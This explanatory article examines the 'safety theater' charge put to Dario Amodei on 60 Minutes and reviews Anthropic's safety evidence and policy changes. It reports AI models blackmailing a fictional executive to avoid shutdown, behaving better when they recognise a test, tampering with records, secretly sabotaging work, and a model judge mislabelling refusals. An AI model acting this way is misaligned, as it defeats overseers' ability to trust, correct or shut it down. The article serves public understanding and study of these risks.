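# The "safety theater" charge Anderson Cooper put to Dario Amodei on 60 Minutes

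## What was said on 60 Minutes, and what "safety theater" means

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, started it in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other colleagues who left the rival company OpenAI with him. It develops and sells Claude, a family of AI models that answer questions, write code and increasingly carry out whole tasks on their own. Anthropic also tests Claude for dangerous abilities and publishes some of the results, so it warns the public about a technology it is competing to build.

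On Sunday 16 November 2025 the CBS programme 60 Minutes broadcast Anderson Cooper's segment on Anthropic. The company was then worth $183 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, the written article on the segment. It had about 60 research teams looking for threats, building safeguards and studying the economic effects of AI. Congress had passed no law requiring commercial AI developers to test their models for safety, which left the companies largely to police themselves. The network's preview, CBS News' *Anthropic*, described a firm that had "centered its brand around AI safety and transparency". Having that brand while largely policing itself left Anthropic open to the "safety theater" charge that Cooper put to Amodei.

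### The exchange

Cooper's question came fairly early, before viewers had seen any of Anthropic's experiments. *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Video Highlight's automatic summary of the video, places it just after Amodei argued that AI companies should talk openly about the dangers of their products, as tobacco and opioid companies had failed to do. Cooper attributed the charge to others, telling Amodei that "some people say" that "this is safety theater", and that it is good branding and good for business.

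Amodei replied that some of the things "just can be verified now" and are not safety theater; they are "actually things the model can do". For some of it, he said, "it will depend on the future". He concluded, "we're not always gonna be right, but we're calling it as best we can."

CBS's written article includes the first and last of those sentences but omits the two in the middle. The cut may have been made only for length, but it changes what Amodei seems to be talking about. In the article, his words come right after the criticism that Anthropic's approach is safety theater, so readers will naturally assume that "the things" anyone can verify are parts of that approach, such as the testing, the safeguards and the promises. The missing sentences show that he meant Claude's abilities. It is easy to misunderstand him this way even from the video. Video Highlight's *Artificial Intelligence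 in 2025*, an automatic summary of a compilation that included the segment, has Amodei saying that some "safety measures" can be verified now, while the same site's summary of the segment alone refers to the models' capabilities.

A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because testers can set the task and watch what it does. That result doesn't show that a safeguard works, or that the company will keep to the safeguard when it becomes expensive. In the blackmail test, a staged experiment, Claude threatened a fictional employee when it was about to be shut down. CBS also reported Anthropic's statement that it had since made changes and that Claude no longer attempted blackmail when re-tested. That statement concerns a safety measure, and Amodei's remark about verification does not cover it.

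Amodei responded as if Cooper had accused him of exaggerating AI's dangers, but the charge was safety theater. Showing that the dangers are real does not rebut it. In the answer that aired, Amodei did not address whether the safeguards work or whether Anthropic would keep to them even if doing so hurt the company, though he may have said more in the interview than CBS broadcast. He came nearer to the first point later in the segment, when he said that Anthropic had detected and shut down operations by hackers and criminals who had misused Claude. That is the company's own account of its safeguards, and it does not address the second point.

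Amodei said that some things "can be verified" without saying by whom, and Anthropic's own staff ran the experiments in the segment. A claim that outsiders could check deserves less trust than one they have checked. He left other claims for the future to settle, including some of his most alarming, such as the prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. Nobody could have tested that in November 2025. Amodei was candid in admitting the uncertainty, though the admission also did him no harm in the broadcast.

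### How Reason and Fortune retold it

Press accounts of the exchange disagree about whether Amodei denied the charge. *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation*, published in the libertarian magazine Reason, left the words about branding out of Cooper's question and reported that Amodei "equivocated". As evidence it quoted only the end of his reply, about not always being right, and omitted his claim that some things could be checked at once. "Equivocated" seems unfair, because Amodei separated what a test can settle from what only time can. The word would have been fairer as a criticism of his saying nothing about safeguards in that answer, but Reason objected instead that the regulation he favours would suit companies rich enough to comply with it.

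Fortune broadened Amodei's denial. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, wrote that Amodei denied to Cooper that Anthropic was taking part in safety theater, but Amodei's denial was about what the model can do, not the company as a whole. Rogelberg also reported the critics as charging that Anthropic's strategy "offers no promises to actually implement safeguards on the technology", which was not in Cooper's question. Taken literally, that charge is wrong, because Anthropic had published such promises in 2023 in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The better-informed critics dispute whether such promises hold.

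The Fortune article was also updated after the broadcast. Fortune published a version on 17 November 2025, the day after the interview aired, but the text on its site is dated 19 February 2026. Briefly's aggregator page, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*, preserves the original opening, which says the interview "aired on Sunday"; the later text says it "aired in November 2025". The additions include two events from February 2026, the resignation of Mrinank Sharma, an Anthropic safety researcher who wrote of having seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", and Amodei's remark on the Dwarkesh Podcast about the "incredible amount of commercial pressure" on the company. Cooper therefore could not have had Sharma's resignation in mind when he asked his question. Sharma's letter is still evidence about Anthropic, but it is limited because the lines Fortune quotes describe pressure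 in general terms and do not identify any safeguard that the company gave up.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Safety theater" adapts "security theater", a phrase that the security technologist Bruce Schneier coined in his book *Beyond Fear* (2003). He wrote there that some countermeasures "provide the feeling of security instead of the reality" (quoted in the entry *Security Theater* on Barry Popik's website). In *Beyond Security Theater*, Schneier (2009) defined the term more fully as measures that "make people feel more secure without doing anything to actually improve their security". One of his examples is the National Guard troops who carried unloaded guns at American airports in the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

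Schneier had already explained his term "security theater" on 60 Minutes in December 2008, in a report on airport screening by the correspondent Lesley Stahl (CBS News, *Expert: TSA Screening Is Security Theater*, 2008). Schneier on Security's *Screening the TSA* quotes his explanation: "security measures that look good, but don't actually do anything".

At an AI company, safety theater is safety activity that looks protective but neither reduces the danger nor constrains the company. Airport security has no real equivalent of that constraint, because soldiers in a terminal guard against somebody else's bomb, while Anthropic guards against misbehaviour and misuse of its own product. One sign of a real safeguard is therefore that it sometimes gets in the company's way, for example by delaying a release or holding back a feature that customers want.

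Several other things are also called theater, including hype, which is an inflated statement about a danger. Hype frightens people, while safety theater reassures them. CBS's article puts the two charges together. It reports that some in Silicon Valley call Amodei an alarmist who overhypes the risks to help his business, then gives his answer to the charge of theater. The two charges can both hold if the alarm is about AI in general and the reassurance is about Anthropic in particular. If the technology is terrifying, customers and governments have a reason to prefer the firm that looks careful.

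Schneier's definition is about what a measure does, not what the people behind it believe, so a useless safeguard is not in itself evidence of bad faith. A passage in *Entries Tagged "security theater"*, on his blog Schneier on Security, compares theater to what Randy Steve Waldman called rational astrology: something that people "treat as though it works, generally for social or institutional reasons", with little evidence that it does. An AI laboratory could easily fall into this if a test became standard and passing it came to count as safety. If researchers try a method, find that it does not work and say so publicly, that is failed research and gives nobody false comfort. If a company then presents the same method as protection, the public is falsely reassured, like the travellers who saw the unloaded guns, even if the researchers are sincere.

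Some safety work is useful and also helps sales. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses at the time of the broadcast, and Amodei told Fortune in January 2026 that "Businesses value trust and reliability". A model that might lock its owners out of their own systems is both dangerous and a bad product. Preventing that is "good for business", which doesn't discredit the work. But an observer can learn little from it about what Anthropic would do if safety and sales conflicted.

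Schneier also argued that the measures that stop terrorists are mostly intelligence and investigation, which the public hardly sees. What an AI company shows on television is likewise a poor sample of what it does, which makes its work harder to judge from outside. Whether safety work is publicized does not show whether it is theater. The passage on rational astrology explains that theater can succeed because cosmetic measures can reassure people who do not understand security, and most viewers of 60 Minutes are in that position with AI.

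### Three claims in one question

Cooper's question packs together claims that need different evidence:

1. The dangers are exaggerated.
2. The safety measures do not constrain the company.
3. The motive is profit or influence.

Most people who accuse Anthropic of exaggerating think that AI is less dangerous than the company says. A month before the broadcast, David Sacks, who was in charge of AI policy at the White House, accused the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025). Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to serve itself and burden its competitors. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation when Anthropic announced that it had thwarted a largely automated cyberattack. Rogelberg quotes him as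 saying that people who want regulatory capture were "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that the law would eliminate open-source models, which anyone may download and modify.

The claim about constraint usually comes from people who believe the warnings, since a weak safeguard would hardly matter if there were nothing to guard against. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, is a later example. In September 2026 he wrote that the industry understands the potential risks and is moving ahead anyway, according to PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). His complaint differs from that of Sacks, who accused Anthropic of crying wolf.

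These critics' cases can't simply be added together, because much of the evidence for one counts against the other. Each solid demonstration that Claude can do something dangerous weakens Sacks's argument and strengthens Coxon's. If Amodei was right in his reply that the alarming abilities are real, he answered part of Sacks's claim but made Coxon's more pressing.

The division into camps is not perfect. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, calls one of Anthropic's safeguards security theater because she doubts the danger. The safeguard is a classifier, a filter meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a nuclear weapon. Khlaaf argues in the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon* that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets,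 the filter has nothing to block. Her use of the term is closer to Schneier's original than most criticism of AI companies is. He thought politicians put on security theater against "movie-plot threats", overly specific attack scenarios that grip the imagination, so he also connected empty measures with badly chosen threats. However, Khlaaf's argument depends on Claude never having had access to nuclear secrets, and it concerns only this safeguard. It does not apply to cyber espionage, since according to Anthropic, hackers it believed were backed by China had already used Claude for that.

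The claim about motive is compatible with either of the other two claims but doesn't establish them. A company can profit from a true warning, and it can lobby for a rule that would both protect the public and hamper its rivals. Albergotti, drawing on years of covering companies and their public relations, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking". That is one journalist's impression, and if correct, it shows only that they mean what they say. Sincere people often overestimate dangers, and a sincere chief executive can still run a company that drops a safeguard when a competitor gets ahead.

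## Which of Anthropic's warnings can be checked

Amodei told Cooper that some of the alarming things in the segment could be verified immediately. This is truer of some examples than others. Anyone who pays for access to the models can rerun the blackmail test. Checking the "panic" that Anthropic's researchers reported inside Claude requires access to the model's internals, and checking the Chinese espionage campaign requires the company's logs. The jobs forecast runs to about 2030, so it can't be fully checked yet.

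### The blackmail test

Anthropic first reported the behaviour in May 2025, in the technical document that accompanied Claude 4, and published the full experiment the next month. A model plays "Alex", an agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company called SummitBridge. In the main version, its instructions are to serve American interests. The emails show that the company is adopting a more global outlook and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares this outlook. They also show that Johnson is having an affair. CBS's article mentions the shutdown and the affair but not the goal Alex was given.

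The researchers ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The chart at the top of Anthropic's report shows only those five models. Among the other 11, GPT-4o blackmailed in 15% of runs, Claude Haiku 3.5 in 10%, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did with this prompt. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) wrongly gives the chart's range, 79% to 96%, as the range for all 16 models.

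When Anthropic's researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. With the threat alone, Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. These comparisons are better evidence than the headline rate because they show that the threat and the conflict produce the behaviour. In the full scenario, an explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's blackmail rate only to 37%.

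Anthropic released the code, so outsiders could inspect everything down to the wording of the fictional emails. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, did so and quoted some of them. Inspect Evals' *Agentic Misalignment*, a version of the test in the UK government's open library of AI evaluations, includes results from a rerun:

| Model and condition | Anthropic (100 runs) | Inspect Evals (10 runs) |
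|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Opus 4, blackmail, no assigned goal | 86% | 80% |
| GPT-4.1, blackmail | 80% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, blackmail | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o, blackmail | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4, leaking secrets, no threat of replacement | 57% | 100% |

With only ten runs, nine blackmails are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, but the rerun does confirm that Opus 4 blackmails often in this scenario. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap between the rerun's leaking result and Anthropic's, since a model with a true rate of 57% would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of leaking in all ten runs. Differences in the code or the grading may explain the gap. Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and some text matching to classify the transcripts, whereas the port uses Claude Sonnet 4 by default.

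A more recent paper, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), reran the blackmail and corporate espionage scenarios on models from several companies while testing a way of prompting models to reason about ethics. The models mostly refused. The paper concluded that a real test would now need harder and less public scenarios. Because the original test was published, others could check it, but developers could also train their models against it.

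### Was the scenario too contrived?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made the most careful version of this objection. *Lessons from a Chimp* compares research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic researchers prompted the signs they hoped to see. The paper distinguishes capability, what a system can do, from propensity, what it tends to do. An actor who plays a gangster convincingly shows that he can act like one, but reveals little about how he behaves at home. The researchers think the blackmail test has the same problem, because Anthropic wrote a story in which blackmail was the obvious next move.

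Anthropic concedes most of the facts behind this. Its researchers repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive was out of reach, and that Johnson's likely successors agreed with him. They also acknowledged a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model that finds an affair mentioned in a few emails may treat it as something the plot requires it to use.

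Anthropic says it was looking for failures before they happen in real use, and that it never offered the rates as an estimate of everyday behaviour. At the time it knew of no such failure in real use. It also asked Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test. In 500 runs, the model blackmailed 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in an evaluation. On that evidence, a more realistic scenario might produce more blackmail. But Anthropic cautions that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this result is suggestive at best.

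Models seem much less likely to resort to blackmail when they have another way to raise concerns. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites a study of ten models in which an externally governed channel for escalating concerns cut blackmail from 38.73% to 1.21%. That drop supports Summerfield and colleagues on propensity, and it suggests a practical safeguard for anyone who deploys such an agent.

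A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the scenario was so lurid because the team wanted an example for policymakers that was "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison 2026). A vivid demonstration can still be sound. Amodei's reply was about things "the model can do", and the test supports that claim. It doesn't show that Claude is prone to blackmail, though a viewer might conclude that it does.

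### The retest

CBS did not name the version of Claude that passed Anthropic's retest. The newest Claude models on sale that week were Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, so CBS probably meant one or both. Six months later, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) disclosed that these were the only two released models Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the test.

Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that such training lowered misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. It brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, yet in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. The statement on television was therefore probably accurate but less reassuring than it sounded. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the findings that explain why.

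The percentages in *Teaching Claude Why* are separate from the 96% figure. They are averages over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) on experimental versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a different model from Opus 4. The starting rate was 22%. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced it only to 15%, but the rate fell to about 3% when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its ethics. The researchers then matched that result with far less data, using ordinary conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks the AI for advice. Because these conversations are so unlike the tests, this result is better evidence that the model has learned something general.

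Anthropic applied these broader methods to its released models from Opus 4.5 onwards. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the company's tests, but Kutasov and colleagues describe this result as "not a guarantee of safety across all possible situations".

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to take that caveat seriously. It reports that when Anthropic's researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signals that it was being evaluated, the model's blackmail rate on the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Its perfect score therefore depended partly on recognizing the test.

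They also looked for other failures and found them in Claude and its competitors. In one simulation, a user asks an AI agent to help wind up a company while hiding a suspicious payment from investors. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with the company's records in 8 of 20 runs, the newer Opus 4.8 in 1 of 20, and DeepSeek V4 in every run. In another, an agent at an AI laboratory has to run an experiment it objects to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model sabotaged it secretly, but Opus 4.6 interfered openly and without permission in 13 runs. In a further case, Opus 4.5 steered a hesitant fictional employee towards disclosing confidential safety results.

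The team searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these numbers can't be used to rank the models. It published all the transcripts, which lets outsiders judge the episodes. Several of its members work at Anthropic or did the research on an Anthropic fellowship, though one is from the UK institute.

### "Panic" inside Claude

On 60 Minutes, Anthropic researcher Joshua Batson explained the blackmail by pointing to activity inside the model. When Claude recognized that it was about to be shut down, his team saw patterns they identified as panic. Outsiders can send Claude messages and read its replies but cannot see those patterns.

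The published research came five months after the broadcast. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's internal activity over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. This gave them a direction in the model's activity, or "vector", for each emotion. They could then measure how strongly a vector was present, or add it to the model's activity and observe what changed, which is called steering.

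In the blackmail scenario, the team focused on the vector for "desperate". Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that this vector spiked as the model reasoned that only minutes remained and decided on blackmail. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios (a figure unrelated to the 22% in *Teaching Claude Why*). Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate and steering towards "calm" lowered it, so the vectors affect what the model does and aren't just labels that researchers attached afterwards. Anthropic adds that none of this shows whether the model feels anything.

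Outsiders have confirmed part of the method on other models. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, rebuilt it from the written description because Anthropic had not released the code, and applied it to two small open models. In both, the main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, as it had in Claude. Its correlation with human ratings peaked at 0.76 in one model and 0.83 in the other, compared with 0.81 for Claude. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar structure and treats the agreement between independent studies as evidence that it is real. But Sofroniew and colleagues had called this structure unsurprising, and van der Ben and colleagues left the steering experiment for future work. The outside evidence is weakest on the question that mattered on television, whether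 an emotion-like state pushes the model towards blackmail.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers a rival explanation, that the vectors may track situations people describe in emotional language. A model that represents "an agent running out of options" would activate the "desperate" vector, because stories about such agents are full of desperation. This fits one of Anthropic's own results, that steering Claude towards "desperate" made it cheat more on programming tasks, sometimes in calm and methodical prose. Peiris proposes deciding between the explanations by running the emotion measurements on episodes where a Claude model concealed what it was doing. That requires Anthropic's data and its access to the model, so for now Anthropic would have to test its own explanation.

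### The espionage report

The espionage claim rests on different private evidence. Days before the broadcast, Anthropic reported that the suspected Chinese hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations, with Claude doing 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. Security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can use to search their own systems for the same intruders. Without those, readers had to take Anthropic's word for who the attackers were and how much Claude did.

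Evidence from outside the company has since made it more believable that models can act against real systems with little help. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a UK evaluation in which agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions online. The evaluation does not corroborate the attribution to China or the 80 to 90% figure.

### The jobs forecast

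Reason found very little evidence for Amodei's forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within five years. The magazine pointed out that quarterly job losses, as a share of employment, had been falling for 30 years. It cited a Stanford study that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, a drop it considered disappointing but no apocalypse. It also accused Amodei of assuming a fixed amount of work, when past innovations had created jobs as well as destroyed them.

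The history is a fair reason for doubt, but it doesn't settle the matter, because new industries can take longer than five years to absorb the workers old ones lay off. Reason makes a weaker argument when it quotes Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, as saying that the loss of half of these jobs over five years would equal about six weeks of normal turnover in the labour market. Most people who leave a job in normal turnover find another one, whereas Amodei forecasts that many of the people who lose these jobs would not.

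The Stanford study is the most direct evidence that Reason cites. The 6% fall in employment among young workers in the exposed occupations could be an early sign of lost entry-level work, though it is far smaller than the forecast loss of half. The study's figures stop in September 2025, two months before the broadcast, so they can't show whether the forecast is coming true.

Counting from the broadcast, the forecast runs until November 2030. It will have missed if American unemployment has not reached 10% by then, or if well over half of the entry-level white-collar jobs of 2025 still exist. But Amodei said only that AI "could" do this, and he told CBS News that he found it hard to imagine no significant impact "without intervention", so a government programme might later be used to excuse a miss. An ordinary financial crisis could also push unemployment above 10% even if AI played no part,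 so judging the forecast fairly will require evidence of why the jobs disappeared as well as how many did.

### Why a safeguard is harder to verify than a danger

A single transcript of a blackmail attempt can prove that a model is capable of attempting blackmail, but no single transcript can prove that a safeguard works, which is a claim about every situation the model might encounter. Even if a model behaves well in all 100 runs of one scenario, its failure rate in that scenario could still be as high as about 3%. That estimate doesn't cover other scenarios, and it assumes that the model would behave the same way if it believed the situation was real.

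Safeguards can also fail in ways that a test of the model's behaviour would miss. AI companies increasingly use one model to grade or monitor another. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models transcripts in which another Claude had refused an order on moral grounds, and asked whether the other Claude had followed the order. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model when it appeared in April 2026, gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time when told that labelling the refusal as non-compliance would train such refusals out of future models. The rate fell to 16.7% when the prompt reversed the consequence. Stricter definitions reduced the error to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to answer. The team chose transcripts that touched on values Claude tends to defend, so the rate elsewhere may be much lower. A company that relied on such a judge could be told that a model had followed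 an order it had refused.

The UK AI Security Institute has come closer to checking the safeguard itself. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They confirmed no sabotage, although Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. This finding, from people who don't work for Anthropic, is reassuring about one kind of misconduct in one setting.

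None of the examples on 60 Minutes was evidence of that kind. To show that its fix for blackmail works, Anthropic would need to let outsiders choose scenarios the model has not been trained on, and give them enough access to tell whether the model recognizes the test.

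## Whether the safety commitments constrain the company

Critics who believe Anthropic's warnings care less about how well its safeguards work than about whether any of them could stop the company from doing something profitable, because even a safeguard that works protects people only while the company keeps it. Anthropic writes its own safety rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can rewrite them. In February 2026 it rewrote them and dropped the promise these critics had valued most, that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind its models.

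### The promise to pause

In the first version of the RSP, in September 2023, Anthropic promised that if a model became able to do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon, the company would have a matching set of safeguards in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. It described ASL-2 and the stricter ASL-3 in detail and left the higher levels largely undefined. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes what Anthropic said it would do if its safeguards were not ready for its models: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

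The promise always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could also loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

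The policy did produce at least one substantial safeguard. In its post explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) says the RSP made it develop the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated them in May 2025 as part of ASL-3. But it says ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so the episode doesn't show what the company would do if it found the cost of a safeguard ruinous.

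Two smaller episodes are less flattering. In October 2024, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the company admitted finishing a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushed testing. In May 2025, the month ASL-3 came into force, Anthropic amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Both changes were public and may have been sensible, but they show how easily the company could loosen a rule that it had trouble meeting or would soon have to meet.

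### What version 3.0 removed and what it kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Some former promises are now only recommendations, including the promise of security strong enough to stop government hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

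The company still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Williams and Freund stress that the rewrite did not lower any of the safeguards already in place. The promises it weakened were about safeguards that future models would need.

One of those promises was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make a formal case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was getting harder. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold and kept only a much higher one. It had, however, already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, before the threshold required one. Anthropic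 also argued that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. That is a good argument against the old rules, but the same incentive is a reason to be wary of how the company had been applying them.

Three promises that depend on what competitors do remain in an appendix. The two that could delay Anthropic's own models apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The third promise, to match a competitor's better safeguard, is not limited to highly capable models.

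| Situation, as judged by Anthropic | What it promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' protections | Yes |
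| Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Neither promise to delay applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the rewrite. Stopping would hurt the company most in that situation.

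The chief executive and a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors and was set up to hold the company to its mission. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as any company is. Version 3.2 did more by letting the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

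### Open withdrawal or broken promise

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that this was a U-turn.

Anthropic gave further reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials ended. The federal government had not acted as Anthropic had hoped. Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state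 attackers "currently not possible".

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to accept it. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something else, which they think was the best option. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their main worry is that a company that publishes a report admitting to unacceptable risk and releases the model anyway will face much less outcry than one that breaks a promise to stop.

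Mowshowitz agrees that openly withdrawing a commitment is better than quietly breaking it later, but argues that Anthropic still broke promises people had relied on. His evidence is mostly past statements by its employees. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at the company, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it could not have read the policy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that it stated clearly where the lines were, and that he had not promised they would never move. Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding.

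Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. He thinks version 3.0 is the better policy, but wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He said this reflected "pretty poor judgement" and included himself in the criticism. He also accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who cared about safety.

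Thomas's admission matters for the charge of safety theater, which is stronger for the years before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Employees presented the pause as binding, and the company gained goodwill and recruits from a constraint it later decided it could not keep to. Dropping the promise was not theater, because it took away a reassurance. Before then, the policy did lead to real safeguards, but as a guarantee that Anthropic would stop, it was much weaker than many people believed.

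### Publishing the risks instead

Anthropic offered public reporting in place of the pause. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that the company calls ambitious but not binding, and the company grades its own progress towards them. By April 2026 it had announced that two were complete. One was to launch a set of research projects on security, a fairly easy goal to meet, and Anthropic then replaced it with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

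The Risk Reports are more substantial. Every three to six months Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including the most significant ones it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead. Anthropic requires itself to get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, board or Trust decide whether the public version omits too much. Williams and Freund say the company will "effectively be grading its own homework".

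Before its rules required outside reviews, Anthropic was already seeking them, mainly from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In May, METR (2026) found that one section of the first Risk Report, on the danger of AI automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response.

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and disclosed a gap in its chemical and biological classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists other disclosures, including that a production training run had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour and that unmonitored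 agents had access to sensitive resources. A company that wanted only to look safe would have had little reason to publish any of this. But the classifiers with the eleven-month gap are the safeguard that Anthropic cites as the RSP's main success.

METR's review of the misalignment section followed in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that their best guess was a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its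 monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

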